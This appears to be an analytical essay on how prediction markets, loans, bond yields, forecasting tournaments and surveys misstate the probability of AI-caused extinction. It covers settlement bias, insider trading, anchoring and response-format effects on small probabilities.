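In the case most relevant to AI companies, US authorities arrested a Google information security engineer in May. They allege that the engineer used inside information to bet on what people were searching for on Google and made more than $1 million, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). On September 2, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*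 (2026).

### Insiders on AI releases and incidents

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective considers the risk of insider trading highest when a group inside an institution decides the outcome, as with a military strike or an interest rate. An AI model release fits that description, because many employees may know the date before the public does. An incident at an AI company is similar if staff learn of it first. But if the contract pays out only if the incident is publicly reported, an insider also needs to know whether it will be.

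In these markets, inside information should make cheap contracts win more often than their prices imply, at least until other traders notice the buying. For example, 5 cents may be far too low a price for a contract on a release that the company has already scheduled. A sudden run of large purchases is therefore evidence that the event is more likely than the earlier price implied.

That effect doesn't seem strong enough to reverse the usual bias, since technology longshots on Polymarket lost money on average. But the category is broad, and the average could hide some contracts on which staff traded profitably.

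Rules may also keep staff out of the market. An AI company can forbid its employees to bet on its products, and the Google case shows that employees who do so could be prosecuted. Kalshi has introduced employment checks for selected markets (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket Military Trades May Be Broadcasting Insider Signals to Bots and Whales*). If such rules work, sellers have less reason to charge extra for longshots, but the price no longer reflects what the staff know.

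### Insiders on AI catastrophe

Staff at an AI company may know that an unreleased model has dangerous abilities, or that a serious incident has gone unreported. Knowing this might reasonably raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 0.5% to 1%. But a catastrophe isn't scheduled like a product release, so they can't know whether one will happen decades later.

Shin's formula gives a rough estimate of how much the price depends on how often insiders know the outcome. Suppose again that insiders have 2% of the money and the event has a 0.1% chance, but that they learn the outcome only one time in ten and otherwise bet like everyone else. This is equivalent to people who always know the outcome having 0.2% of the money, and it lowers the price to 0.17%, from 0.46% when the insiders always know. Insiders would know whether a catastrophe will happen by 2100 far less often than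 one time in ten, so fear of them should add very little to the price.

Insiders who do trade have more reason to act on alarming information than on reassuring news. If Yes costs 1 cent and an employee learns that the true chance is 2%, buying Yes doubles their money on average. If they learn instead that the chance is zero, buying No at 99 cents gains only about 1%. Private bad news may therefore raise the price while private good news leaves it unchanged, which would make the price slightly too high on average. The effect is probably weak, because an employee would have to wait for the deadline or hope to resell once the news became public.

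The larger problem may be that the employees with the best information don't trade at all. Their absence makes the price too low if they know of dangers the public has missed, and too high if they know the public's fears are exaggerated. Researchers can't tell from betting data which error has occurred. They can instead survey these employees for a probability, although confidentiality may stop the employees from explaining their answers.

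## What a winning bet is worth after a catastrophe

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI kills everyone by 2050. Yes buyers can never collect the payout, because they win only if everyone is dead, while No buyers collect in every outcome that anyone survives. Even a trader who puts the chance of extinction at 90% has no financial reason to buy Yes, except the hope of reselling it, and every trader would gain by buying No. The price should therefore fall toward zero whatever traders believe, although the lack of interest on their stake may deter No buyers before the price reaches zero.

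### The probability that a price reflects

After a lesser disaster, some bets would still pay. Let *E* be the event that a contract covers and *p* its probability. Let *X* be the outcome in which the bet never settles because money no longer has any use. A trader who buys Yes at a price of π gives up π dollars, which would have been useful only if *X* doesn't happen. In return, the trader gains a dollar if *E* happens and *X* doesn't. The trader breaks even when

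π × (1 − P(*X*)) = *p* × (1 − P(*X*|*E*)),

where P(*X*|*E*) is the chance of non-settlement if *E* happens. Dividing both sides by 1 − P(*X*) gives the price:

π = *p*(1 − P(*X*|*E*)) / (1 − P(*X*)).

This is the probability of *E* given that bets settle. For extinction P(*X*|*E*) is one, so the price is zero.

Suppose a catastrophe has a 5% chance of happening and would prevent bets from settling 60% of the time, and that nothing else would prevent settlement. Out of 100 possible futures, 95 have no catastrophe, two have a catastrophe after which bets settle, and three have a catastrophe after which they don't. Traders can ignore the last three because money is useless there whether or not they bet. The contract pays out in two of the remaining 97, so it trades at about 2.1 cents, less than half the true probability, even if every trader knows that probability is 5%.

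The price alone isn't enough to determine how large the error is. A price of 2.1 cents would also fit a 17% chance of a catastrophe that prevents settlement 90% of the time.

A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias points out that a market has the same problem with any event that stops it from paying, including its own bankruptcy or a hostile new law. The arithmetic differs if the exchange fails while money keeps its value elsewhere, because traders then lose the money they bet. With the same probabilities, a well-informed trader would buy Yes only below 2 cents, buy No only when Yes costs more than 5 cents, and not bet at prices in between.

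### Insurance against a disaster that people survive

The formula treats a dollar as equally useful in every future where bets settle. A disaster that leaves people alive but poor could make each dollar more valuable to them, so they might pay extra beforehand for a contract that pays out then. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains that, in standard theory, an asset's price is its average payoff after weighting each future by how much people value money there. The weight is zero after extinction but can be high in a disaster that people survive.

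Suppose a dollar is worth three times as much after a survivable catastrophe. The two futures in which the contract pays then count as six, so the price is 6/(95 + 6), or about 5.9 cents. This price now slightly overstates the 5% risk.

The two forces are easier to compare in odds. If a dollar is worth *m* times as much after a survivable catastrophe, a fraction *s* of catastrophes allow settlement, and bets always settle when there is no catastrophe, then

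π/(1 − π) = *m* × *s* × *p*/(1 − *p*).

The price is too low when *m* × *s* is below one and too high when it is above one. For a catastrophe with a true probability of 5%, the prices are:

| Catastrophes that prevent settlement | Dollar worth the same | Worth 3 times as much | Worth 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 13.6% | 34.5% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 5.9% | 17.4% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
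| All | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The multiplier of three is an assumption. Economists often use γ, the same measure of caution that determines how traders bet, to describe how much more an extra dollar is worth when spending falls. With γ at 2, a dollar is worth three times as much to someone whose spending has fallen by 42%. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), spending would have to fall by two-thirds to produce the same multiplier.

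Several things could make the multiplier smaller. If the disaster causes high inflation, a payout fixed in dollars buys less. Some traders may expect their own country to escape the worst of it, and if they have enough money, they will sell to the people who want insurance and bring the price back toward 2.1 cents. The multiplier could be below one if the AI systems that caused the disaster also made the survivors rich. We can't estimate the multiplier from betting records, because no market has ever paid out on a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity.

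### Contracts on other AI events

Contracts that don't mention extinction can have the same problem. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will surpass humans at all tasks by some distant date, and that if it does, there is a 30% chance of extinction before a contract on that outcome pays. Then P(*X*) is 15%, and the contract's price is 0.5 × 0.7/0.85, or 41 cents. The market would understate the chance of such AI because nobody would be left to collect in some of the futures where it arrives.

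Events that make extinction less likely are overpriced. Suppose an international moratorium on advanced AI has a 10% chance of happening, and the risk of extinction before the deadline is 20% overall but only 5% with a moratorium. A $1 contract on the moratorium should trade at 0.1 × 0.95/0.8, or 11.9 cents.

These errors are small when the deadline is close, because only extinction before payment matters. If AI passes some test in March and the contract pays in April, a catastrophe three years later doesn't affect the bet. With a 0.5% risk of extinction before payment, even a contract on a moratorium that removed the risk entirely would trade at 10.05 cents instead of 10. This effect can't raise a price by a factor of more than 1/(1 − P(*X*)). For someone who accepts the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of AI extinction by 2100, the increase is at most 0.4%, even for a contract that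 runs until 2100. The effect matters only to people who already think extinction is fairly likely.

A short deadline doesn't correct the underpricing of a contract on the catastrophe itself. If 60% of catastrophes would prevent settlement, the price is about 40% of the true probability whether the contract lasts a week or a decade.

### Manifold's markets on AI doom

Markets on AI extinction trade well above zero. The Manifold market that Accrue listed in June 2026 was at 14% for extinction before 2100. Two others with a 2030 deadline were at 7% and 12% in September 2024, according to a list of related questions on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*. The market at 12% was due to be cancelled in 2027, three years before its deadline.

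Early cancellation is an attempt to avoid the settlement problem. In the ordinary market, people who bet No get paid if humanity survives, and people who bet Yes never get paid. Cancelling the market early removes the advantage of betting No, which may be why the cancelled market had a higher price. But the formula implies a price of zero in the ordinary market, so something other than the payoff kept that price at 7%. The cancelled market is also flawed because nobody is ever paid for being right about 2030, and traders can only guess what others will think before 2027.

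A commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* calls markets like these "mana-weighted polls", after Manifold's play money, mana. People buy Yes to register an opinion, and those who spend more have more influence on the price. Better-informed traders have little reason to correct it, because pushing it down earns very little for years and pushing it up earns nothing. Kendiukhov's list also includes a market on whether an AI that wiped out humanity would resolve the relevant markets correctly.

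The prices have also been inconsistent. A commenter on Manifold noticed that the market on human extinction from any cause before 2030 was trading below a market on extinction caused by AI. The first event includes the second, so it can't be less likely. Anyone who bet against the AI market would have profited if humanity survived, but evidently too few people thought the bet worthwhile.

*Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), a Metaculus question that involves no betting, covers nearly the same outcome as the Manifold market at 14%. In October 2025 its community forecast was 2%, from 76 people. If the lack of a payout were the main distortion on Manifold, the Manifold price should have been the lower of the two. However, the two sites have different users, so the gap may just reflect who takes part.

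Some markets cover disasters that leave survivors. One is Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, the seven-trader market that stood at 5% in March 2025. A commenter there, apparently Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who fears that AI will destroy humanity, wrote that in most cases where this happens, AI kills everyone. The market can pay out only in the narrower case where about half a billion people die and Manifold keeps working. If the 5% is the chance of that case given that bets settle, someone who also sees a 10% chance of AI extinction before 2030 should put the total chance at 10% + 0.9 × 5%, or 14.5%.

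Another proposal, from a discussion on Overcoming Bias, is to bet on near misses, since every kind of extinction has many lesser versions that people would survive. One objection is that an AI able to improve itself rapidly might win outright, with no near misses beforehand. The reply is that the lack of near misses is a feature of the analyst's scenario, not of reality. Even if that is right, the market can supply only the probability of near misses, and somebody still has to estimate how many to expect for each complete catastrophe. If near misses have a 3% chance, extinction has a 0.3% chance at a ratio of ten to one and 1.5% at two to one.

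### Loans that only survivors repay

A pessimist can still gain from a bet on extinction by getting the money first. Econlib (2012) proposed a contract in which an optimist pays the pessimist $1 now and, if the disaster hasn't happened, the pessimist later repays it with a normal return plus a little extra.

The best-known example is a bet between Yudkowsky and the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date, so he would win even after a catastrophe that killed most people.

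Let *q* be the chance that the repayment never comes, *r* the yearly return after inflation that the lender could earn elsewhere, and *T* the number of years. A lender who pays *L* for a promise of *R* breaks even when

(1 − *q*)*R* = *L*(1 + *r*)^*T*.

The Caplan bet runs for 13 years and doubles the money. If Caplan could earn 2% a year elsewhere, he would gain on average as long as *q* was below 35%. At 5% the threshold drops to about 6%, and at 5.5% it reaches zero. The terms therefore depend at least as much on interest rates as on the chance that the world ends, and Caplan described the deal as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

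In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world. A pessimist who can borrow more cheaply from a bank has no financial reason to accept the optimist's terms, so those terms may not reveal what the pessimist believes. Yudkowsky also commented that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong view of his. He wanted Caplan to bet on the world's survival because Caplan had won all his bets, while Yudkowsky had just lost two large ones.

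Another commenter described a bet that deals with the interest problem differently. In 2008 he paid Yudkowsky $10, and Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned with human values and the world survives. Yudkowsky owes the money only if he is wrong about the danger of such an AI, in which case people will be alive to collect it. But the bet covers only the chance of extinction once such an AI exists, not the chance that anyone builds one.

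The lender also has to consider whether the borrower will pay. In 2024 Vasco Grilo gave Greg Colbourn €10,000 in a bet. Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. According to *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Colbourn would owe €20,000 if AI had not killed everyone by the end of 2027. Doubling the money in 3.67 years is a return of about 21% a year. Grilo calculated that he needed to expect at least 60% of the €20,000, assuming he could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The other 40% allows for both extinction and default, and the terms of the loan don't separate the two risks.

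The two risks are hard to separate because a borrower who expects to die before repayment is due has little reason to save for it. The lender can ask for collateral, but the borrower must then set aside money they wanted to spend before the catastrophe. iter.ca's *Loans are bets on doom* adds that a loan would also be worthless to the lender in a utopia where nobody needs money, so its terms reflect the combined chances of catastrophe and utopia.

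These bets are also rare. Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that after Yudkowsky, nobody tried to make the same bet with him until Colbourn did. A few private deals between people at opposite extremes can't replace a market price. The method is least useful for small probabilities. If $200 is a fair repayment when extinction is impossible, a 0.5% chance of extinction raises it to only $201. Ordinary doubts about whether an acquaintance will remember the debt in 13 years would matter far more.

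### Interest rates

Government bonds are loans on a much larger scale, with little risk of default. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that bond yields can reveal whether investors expect AI to either transform the world or end it. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect to be dead. In either case, borrowers have to offer higher interest to attract savings.

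The simplest version of the argument uses a standard equation called the Ramsey rule,

*r* = ρ + *g*/σ.

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *g* is consumption growth, σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years, and ρ measures how much they discount the future. A 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to ρ, and therefore to the interest rate. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1%, growth of 1% a year implies an interest rate of 2%, and the 30% growth that Chow and colleagues use to define a successful transformation implies 31%. They prefer interest rates to share prices as a guide because faster growth could raise share prices while a risk of extinction would lower them.

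In an earlier online post, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is probably decades away, or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come.

Interest rates work better as a test for large risks than for small ones. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, the median superforecaster's 0.38% chance of AI extinction would add about 0.005 percentage points to the interest rate, and the median AI expert's 3% would add about 0.04. Both effects would be too small to distinguish from other changes in bond yields. If investors believed a forecast of a 50% chance of extinction within 20 years, it would add about 3.5 percentage points, which would be hard to miss.

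Even a large risk might not show up in bond yields, because catastrophes that leave survivors push interest rates down. As Andrews and Farboodi note, a safe bond that still pays when everyone is poor is valuable insurance, so people will accept a lower return to own one. Suppose each year has a 2% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of a disaster after which a dollar is worth three times as much. The extinction risk raises the interest rate by about two percentage points and the disaster risk lowers it by about two, so bond yields would be about the same as if neither risk existed.

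The effect of growth on interest rates is also disputed. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to near zero. Such a fall could mask a rise caused by fear of extinction. High rates would be ambiguous as well, because in an earlier model by Maresca (2025), competition to accumulate wealth before transformative AI arrives can raise rates even if people don't expect a disaster.

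Investors also gain little by correcting an interest rate that ignores the risk of extinction. A commenter on Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* argues that nobody will pay a financial analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. An investor who thinks bond yields are too low can bet that they will rise, but benefits only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the money. Otherwise the investor can only save less and spend more now, which hardly affects yields in such a large market.

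The most direct evidence comes from Andrews and Farboodi, who studied US bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, at some maturities by more than 0.1 percentage points on average, and stayed lower for weeks. The declines were concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner. The simple theory would predict higher yields if the releases had raised investors' fears of extinction or their hopes of rapid growth.

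In their simplest model, the average release reduced either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters) by 0.098 percentage points. The second is hard to believe as a full explanation. Thirty such reductions add up to 2.9 percentage points, so investors would have had to start with a yearly probability of at least 2.9%, unless other news kept raising it. Faster AI progress would also have had to reassure them.

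Andrews and Farboodi ran another test using the same logic as the settlement formula. Two bonds that pay on the same date are both worthless in futures where money is useless, so the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect in the other futures. The researchers compared ordinary Treasury bonds with inflation-protected ones, and the ratio for long maturities rose around the releases. Investors must therefore have changed their minds about futures in which money still matters, perhaps by expecting lower inflation. The test can't detect a change in their fear of extinction, because any such change cancels out of the ratio.

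## How people answer questions about very small probabilities

Bettors couldn't collect their winnings after human extinction, so researchers who want a probability of extinction from AI have mostly relied on tournaments and surveys, where people can state probabilities without betting. The answers depend on whom researchers ask, and in at least one experiment they depended far more on how researchers asked the question.

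### The 2022 tournament

The organizers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for harms ranging from annoyance to extinction. They counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. All participants forecast the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, along with a selection of 45 shorter-term questions.

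Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), an interview with an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then revised their forecasts in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organizers merged expert teams with superforecaster teams, and in the final stage each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and they wrote more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on who should win cash prizes for the most useful explanations.

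The final median forecasts for AI were:

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| AI extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

Months of argument did little to bring the experts and superforecasters together. Their estimates of the probability of AI extinction by 2100 began at 6% and 0.5%. The gap later halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms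 their views when nobody will soon be able to prove them wrong. The tournament's shorter-term questions haven't settled the argument either, since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

The experts' 3% comes from only 29 AI specialists. The experts as a whole were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement whose members have long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out.

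### Estimates from 2023 to 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the ninth round, in May and June 2026, the organizers asked about AI catastrophe, defined nearly as it was in the tournament, and told forecasters to assume either slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. These figures are not directly comparable with the tournament's 12%, because each assumes a particular pace of progress.

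The same round included a question about a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. On this question, the public gave the lowest median estimate, at 35%, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI produced higher estimates for extinction than the tournament did. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Each respondent answered two questions about extinction or something similarly bad, and the survey used four wordings in all. The median answer was 5% for three of the wordings and 10% for the fourth. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. The survey's leader wrote in October 2025 that results from a 2024 round were coming soon.

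Broader definitions of catastrophe raise the estimates further. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that in 18 of 24 areas of AI risk, experts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it caused $100 billion in losses, so these figures are a poor guide to the probability of extinction.

In an earlier poll of the American public by the research group Rethink Priorities, the median estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The community forecast on Metaculus for nearly the same outcome was 2% in October 2025.

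### From 2% to one in 30 million

Some of the spread between these figures must come from real disagreement. But the tournament's organizers also got very different answers from a single group of people, 912 college graduates whom they recruited online and asked about the same risks. The group's median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI, both between the superforecasters' medians and the experts'.

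The organizers then went back to the same group with a list of ten events and their probabilities. The list included getting tails on a coin flip (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the respondents had to fill in X so that the risk was "1-in-X":

| How people answered | Extinction from any cause by 2100 | AI extinction by 2100 |
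|---|---|---|
| As a percentage | 5% | 2% |
| As 1 in X, after seeing examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000, or nearly six orders of magnitude.

The organizers changed two things at once, so these results don't show whether the odds or the examples mattered more. There is some evidence that using odds affects people's answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that people generally find "1 in 20" more likely or risky than "5%". Someone expressing the same faint worry in both formats would therefore give a lower probability when answering in odds. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* adds that people usually see percentages between 5 and 95, as in election forecasts, but see odds used for lotteries.

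The examples may have had the larger effect. In a later survey, the organizers removed the rarest events from the list, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that was left. Psychologists use the term anchoring for this tendency to answer close to a number one has just seen. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these people might be badly calibrated, or might only be trying to say that the risk is very low. If they meant only that the risk is very low, one in 30 million is no better a measure of their belief than 2% was.

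Even people whose work involves thinking about risk use numbers this way. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about the risk of AI causing extinction, but answered "maybe like 15%" when asked whether that meant zero.

The answers given in odds also have a problem, so they don't establish that people's true belief is close to one in 30 million and that the 2% was an accident of the format. Superforecasters and experts in the tournament both put the chance of extinction from natural causes alone, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. The public's answer for extinction from all causes combined was 600 times lower. If the estimate for natural causes is even roughly right, many people who answered in odds gave answers that were much too low.

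### Whether experts would change their answers too

Karger said in 2024 that nobody had yet repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. A member of the institute's staff, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because most of the experts had already formed considered views on the risks and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages.

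The commenter who had raised the problem agreed, but pointed out that six orders of magnitude is a large range. If the change of format lowered superforecasters' estimates by only three orders of magnitude and experts' by four, their median estimates for extinction caused by AI by 2100 would fall to about 1 in 260,000 and 1 in 330,000 respectively, and the experts would be less worried than the superforecasters.

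AI researchers' answers to other questions do depend on wording. In the survey described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some respondents named the year by which an AI milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of happening, while others gave its chance of happening within 10, 25 or 50 years. A consistent person would give equivalent answers to both versions, but the two produced different forecasts for every milestone. Expertise therefore doesn't protect against effects of format, although we can infer little from this survey about how large those effects would be near zero.

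Grace (2025) argues in *FAQ* that the 5% median is robust because it hardly changed across the four wordings. It was also 5% among respondents who had barely thought about the subject. This eases the worry that a few committed pessimists produced the result, but does little to address the worry about percentages, because respondents answered in percentages each time. And if people who can't remember thinking about a question give the same figure as everyone else, 5% may partly be what people say when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

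The tournament also gave its participants anchors. Its background material on AI included seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' final median was fairly close to that number, at 3%, while the superforecasters' was well below it. Either the superforecasters resisted the anchor better, or they disagreed with the earlier estimates.

The best evidence that experts can handle small percentages is that they gave 0.004% for natural extinction, in the same format in which they gave 3% for AI. But asteroids have left a record from which people can estimate how often they strike. There is no such record for AI, so experts may rely more on whatever numbers feel natural.

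### Rounding and errors near zero

Many people round percentages to whole numbers, which can turn a small probability into zero or greatly exaggerate it. Suppose ten people all believe a risk is 0.4%. If six of them write 1% and four write 0%, the median is 1%. If two of the six write 0% instead, the median is 0%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends considering frequencies for chances below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals.

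Rounding also discards useful information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) found that forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament became less accurate when rounded into coarser categories. The Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, about forecasting mass atrocities, cites work from the same research program as a reason to keep asking experts for numbers. But most such evidence comes from events with moderate probabilities, and it doesn't show that people can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

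A second problem is that people can overstate a small probability by much more than they can understate it. Someone who believes a risk is 0.1% but misstates it by two percentage points must answer 2.1%, because a probability can't be negative. Suppose everyone in a group believes the risk is 0.1%, but only 40% give that answer, while 30% answer 2.1% and 30% answer zero. The average is 0.67%, almost seven times what they believe, even though equal numbers erred in each direction. The median is still 0.1%, so these errors can't explain a high median unless more than half of the group overstates the risk.

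More than half might, if everyone's answers drift toward the middle of the scale. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, models an answer as a mixture of what a person believes and a default that the layout of the question suggests:

answer = (1 − α) × belief + α × default.

For a yes-or-no question the default is 50%. The weight α is zero for someone who reports exactly what they believe.

In one experiment, 101 people estimated their chance of ranking first in a random group of four. Some gave probabilities for ranking first and not ranking first, so their default was 50%, and their average answer was 38%. Others divided 100% among all four ranks, so their default was 25%, and their average answer was 22%. Participants in both versions had a financial incentive to answer accurately. Lowering the default by 25 points lowered the average answer by 16 points, so the default's weight, α,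 was about 0.64. Removing the default's influence gives an average belief of about 17%, so people who looked overconfident in the first version were actually underconfident.

A much weaker pull would be enough to distort an answer about extinction. The table applies the formula to a yes-or-no question:

| Weight on the default (α) | Answer if the belief is 0.1% | Answer if the belief is 1 in 30 million |
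|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.000003% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 4% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 5.1% | 5.0% |

With a weight of 4%, people who believed that AI extinction had a one-in-30-million chance would answer 2%, just as the public did. The two beliefs in the table differ by a factor of 30,000, but they produce almost the same answer once the weight reaches a few percent. A researcher therefore can't infer from an answer of 2% how small the respondent's actual probability is.

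However, the pull can't be equally strong on every question. The tournament's participants answered 0.004% for natural extinction, so they could have put a weight of at most 0.008% on a 50% default. At that weight, the formula would add only 0.004 percentage points to the experts' 3% for AI. Zihlmann cites research that links the pull to how unsure people are of the right answer, so the pull may well be stronger for AI than for asteroids. Nobody has measured it for either, and all the experiments in the paper involve events far more likely than extinction.

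### Splitting an outcome into scenarios

If answers drift toward a default, researchers can raise the total by asking about several scenarios separately. Suppose AI extinction has a 0.1% chance, made up of five distinct routes with a 0.02% chance each, and people's answers give 1% weight to a default of 50% and 99% weight to the actual chance. They answer 0.6% when asked once about extinction, but 0.52% when asked about each route, which adds up to 2.6%.

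Zihlmann found an effect of this kind in a survey by the German central bank, in which 2,477 people stated how likely various rates of inflation were. Respondents put an average of 9% on rates between −2% and 2% when that range took up a larger share of the answer categories, and 6% when it took up a smaller share. The averages differ only by a factor of 1.5, but both groups were asked about the same economy.

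Listing the routes to an outcome can also make people judge it less likely if they are told the probability of each route, perhaps because seeing many small numbers makes the outcome seem remote. Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024), in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, reanalyzed the experiments behind this finding and traced much of it to a small number of people who gave extremely low answers. Such answers would distort a mean more than a median. They also suggest that some participants misunderstood the numbers, which could easily happen in a survey on extinction too.

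The tournament shows little sign of inflation from splitting. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction was 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.01% from engineered pathogens and 0.004% from natural causes. These add up to about 0.47%, which is less than their median of 1% for extinction from any cause. Medians don't have to add up, and the 1% also covers causes that the organizers didn't list, but if splitting had inflated the separate estimates badly, their sum should have been above 1%.

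The survey of AI researchers allows another rough check on whether answers are pulled toward an even split among the options. An even split gives 20% to each of the survey's five long-run outcomes, but 50% to extinction when the question asks about it directly. If the pull were strong, the direct questions should produce much higher answers. Their medians were 5%, 5% and 10%, compared with 5% for the worst of the five outcomes. The pull therefore looks modest, although respondents' tendency to answer in multiples of five could hide a difference.

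Breaking a catastrophe into successive steps should instead reduce the overstatement, as it did on the racetrack weighting curve. Suppose a 0.1% risk requires three steps, each with a 10% chance. If people put 10% weight on a default of 50%, they would answer 5.1% when asked about the risk directly. When asked about the steps, they would answer 14% for each, which implies a risk of 0.27%. A commenter on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suspects that asking about steps would also lower the tournament's extinction estimates. Many forecasters may have pictured a disaster that kills 99% or 99.99% of people, but leaving fewer than 5,000 survivors means killing about 99.9999%.

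### Treating the unprecedented as impossible

All of this makes the published estimates look too high, but people also make the opposite mistake. Morris describes both, citing Kahneman and Tversky. People usually act as if very unlikely events had no chance of happening, but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. Survey respondents may therefore overestimate a risk that they otherwise ignore.

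An event that has never happened is especially easy to dismiss. Seven of the tournament's participants, six of them superforecasters, put the chance of AI extinction by 2100 at exactly zero. Taken literally, a forecast of zero means that no evidence could change it, because evidence multiplies the existing odds, and zero multiplied by any number is zero. These participants may only have been rounding down. But the median superforecaster's forecast of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 also implies great confidence, since it means expecting to be wrong once in a million such forecasts.

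People who give low numbers aren't always dismissing the possibility, though. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The skeptics put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, and the worried group put it at 25%. For a broader set of disasters over the next 1,000 years, including AI halving the human population, the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the worried group gave 40%. The skeptics evidently could imagine AI causing an unprecedented disaster, but they expected it to take much longer.

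Morris also says that if forecasters can't tell a 0.001% risk from one a thousand times smaller, some advocates of the precautionary principle would treat every risk of the smaller size as if it were the larger. A commenter replied that people are much more likely to say 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% than the reverse, because they almost never deal with the smaller number. If so, treating tiny estimates as larger would make the error worse. Nobody has established which mistake is more common.

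### Experiments that could separate the errors

The simplest experiment would repeat the public survey with experts and superforecasters, changing one thing at a time. One commenter on the tournament's announcement suggested showing some people rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning, and others common events as odds, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll. If the percentage group still gave tiny estimates, the rare examples would be responsible, whereas tiny estimates from the odds group would be due to the format.

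Researchers could also avoid numbers by asking whether AI extinction by 2100 is more or less likely than a random person dying from lightning, which has a probability of 1 in 300,000. Someone who answers 2% when asked for a number but picks lightning as likelier either believes the risk is below 1 in 300,000 or does not understand what 2% means. Someone who answers 1 in 30 million but picks AI extinction has made the opposite error. Morris proposes such comparisons for eliciting very small probabilities. A commenter suggests asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure.

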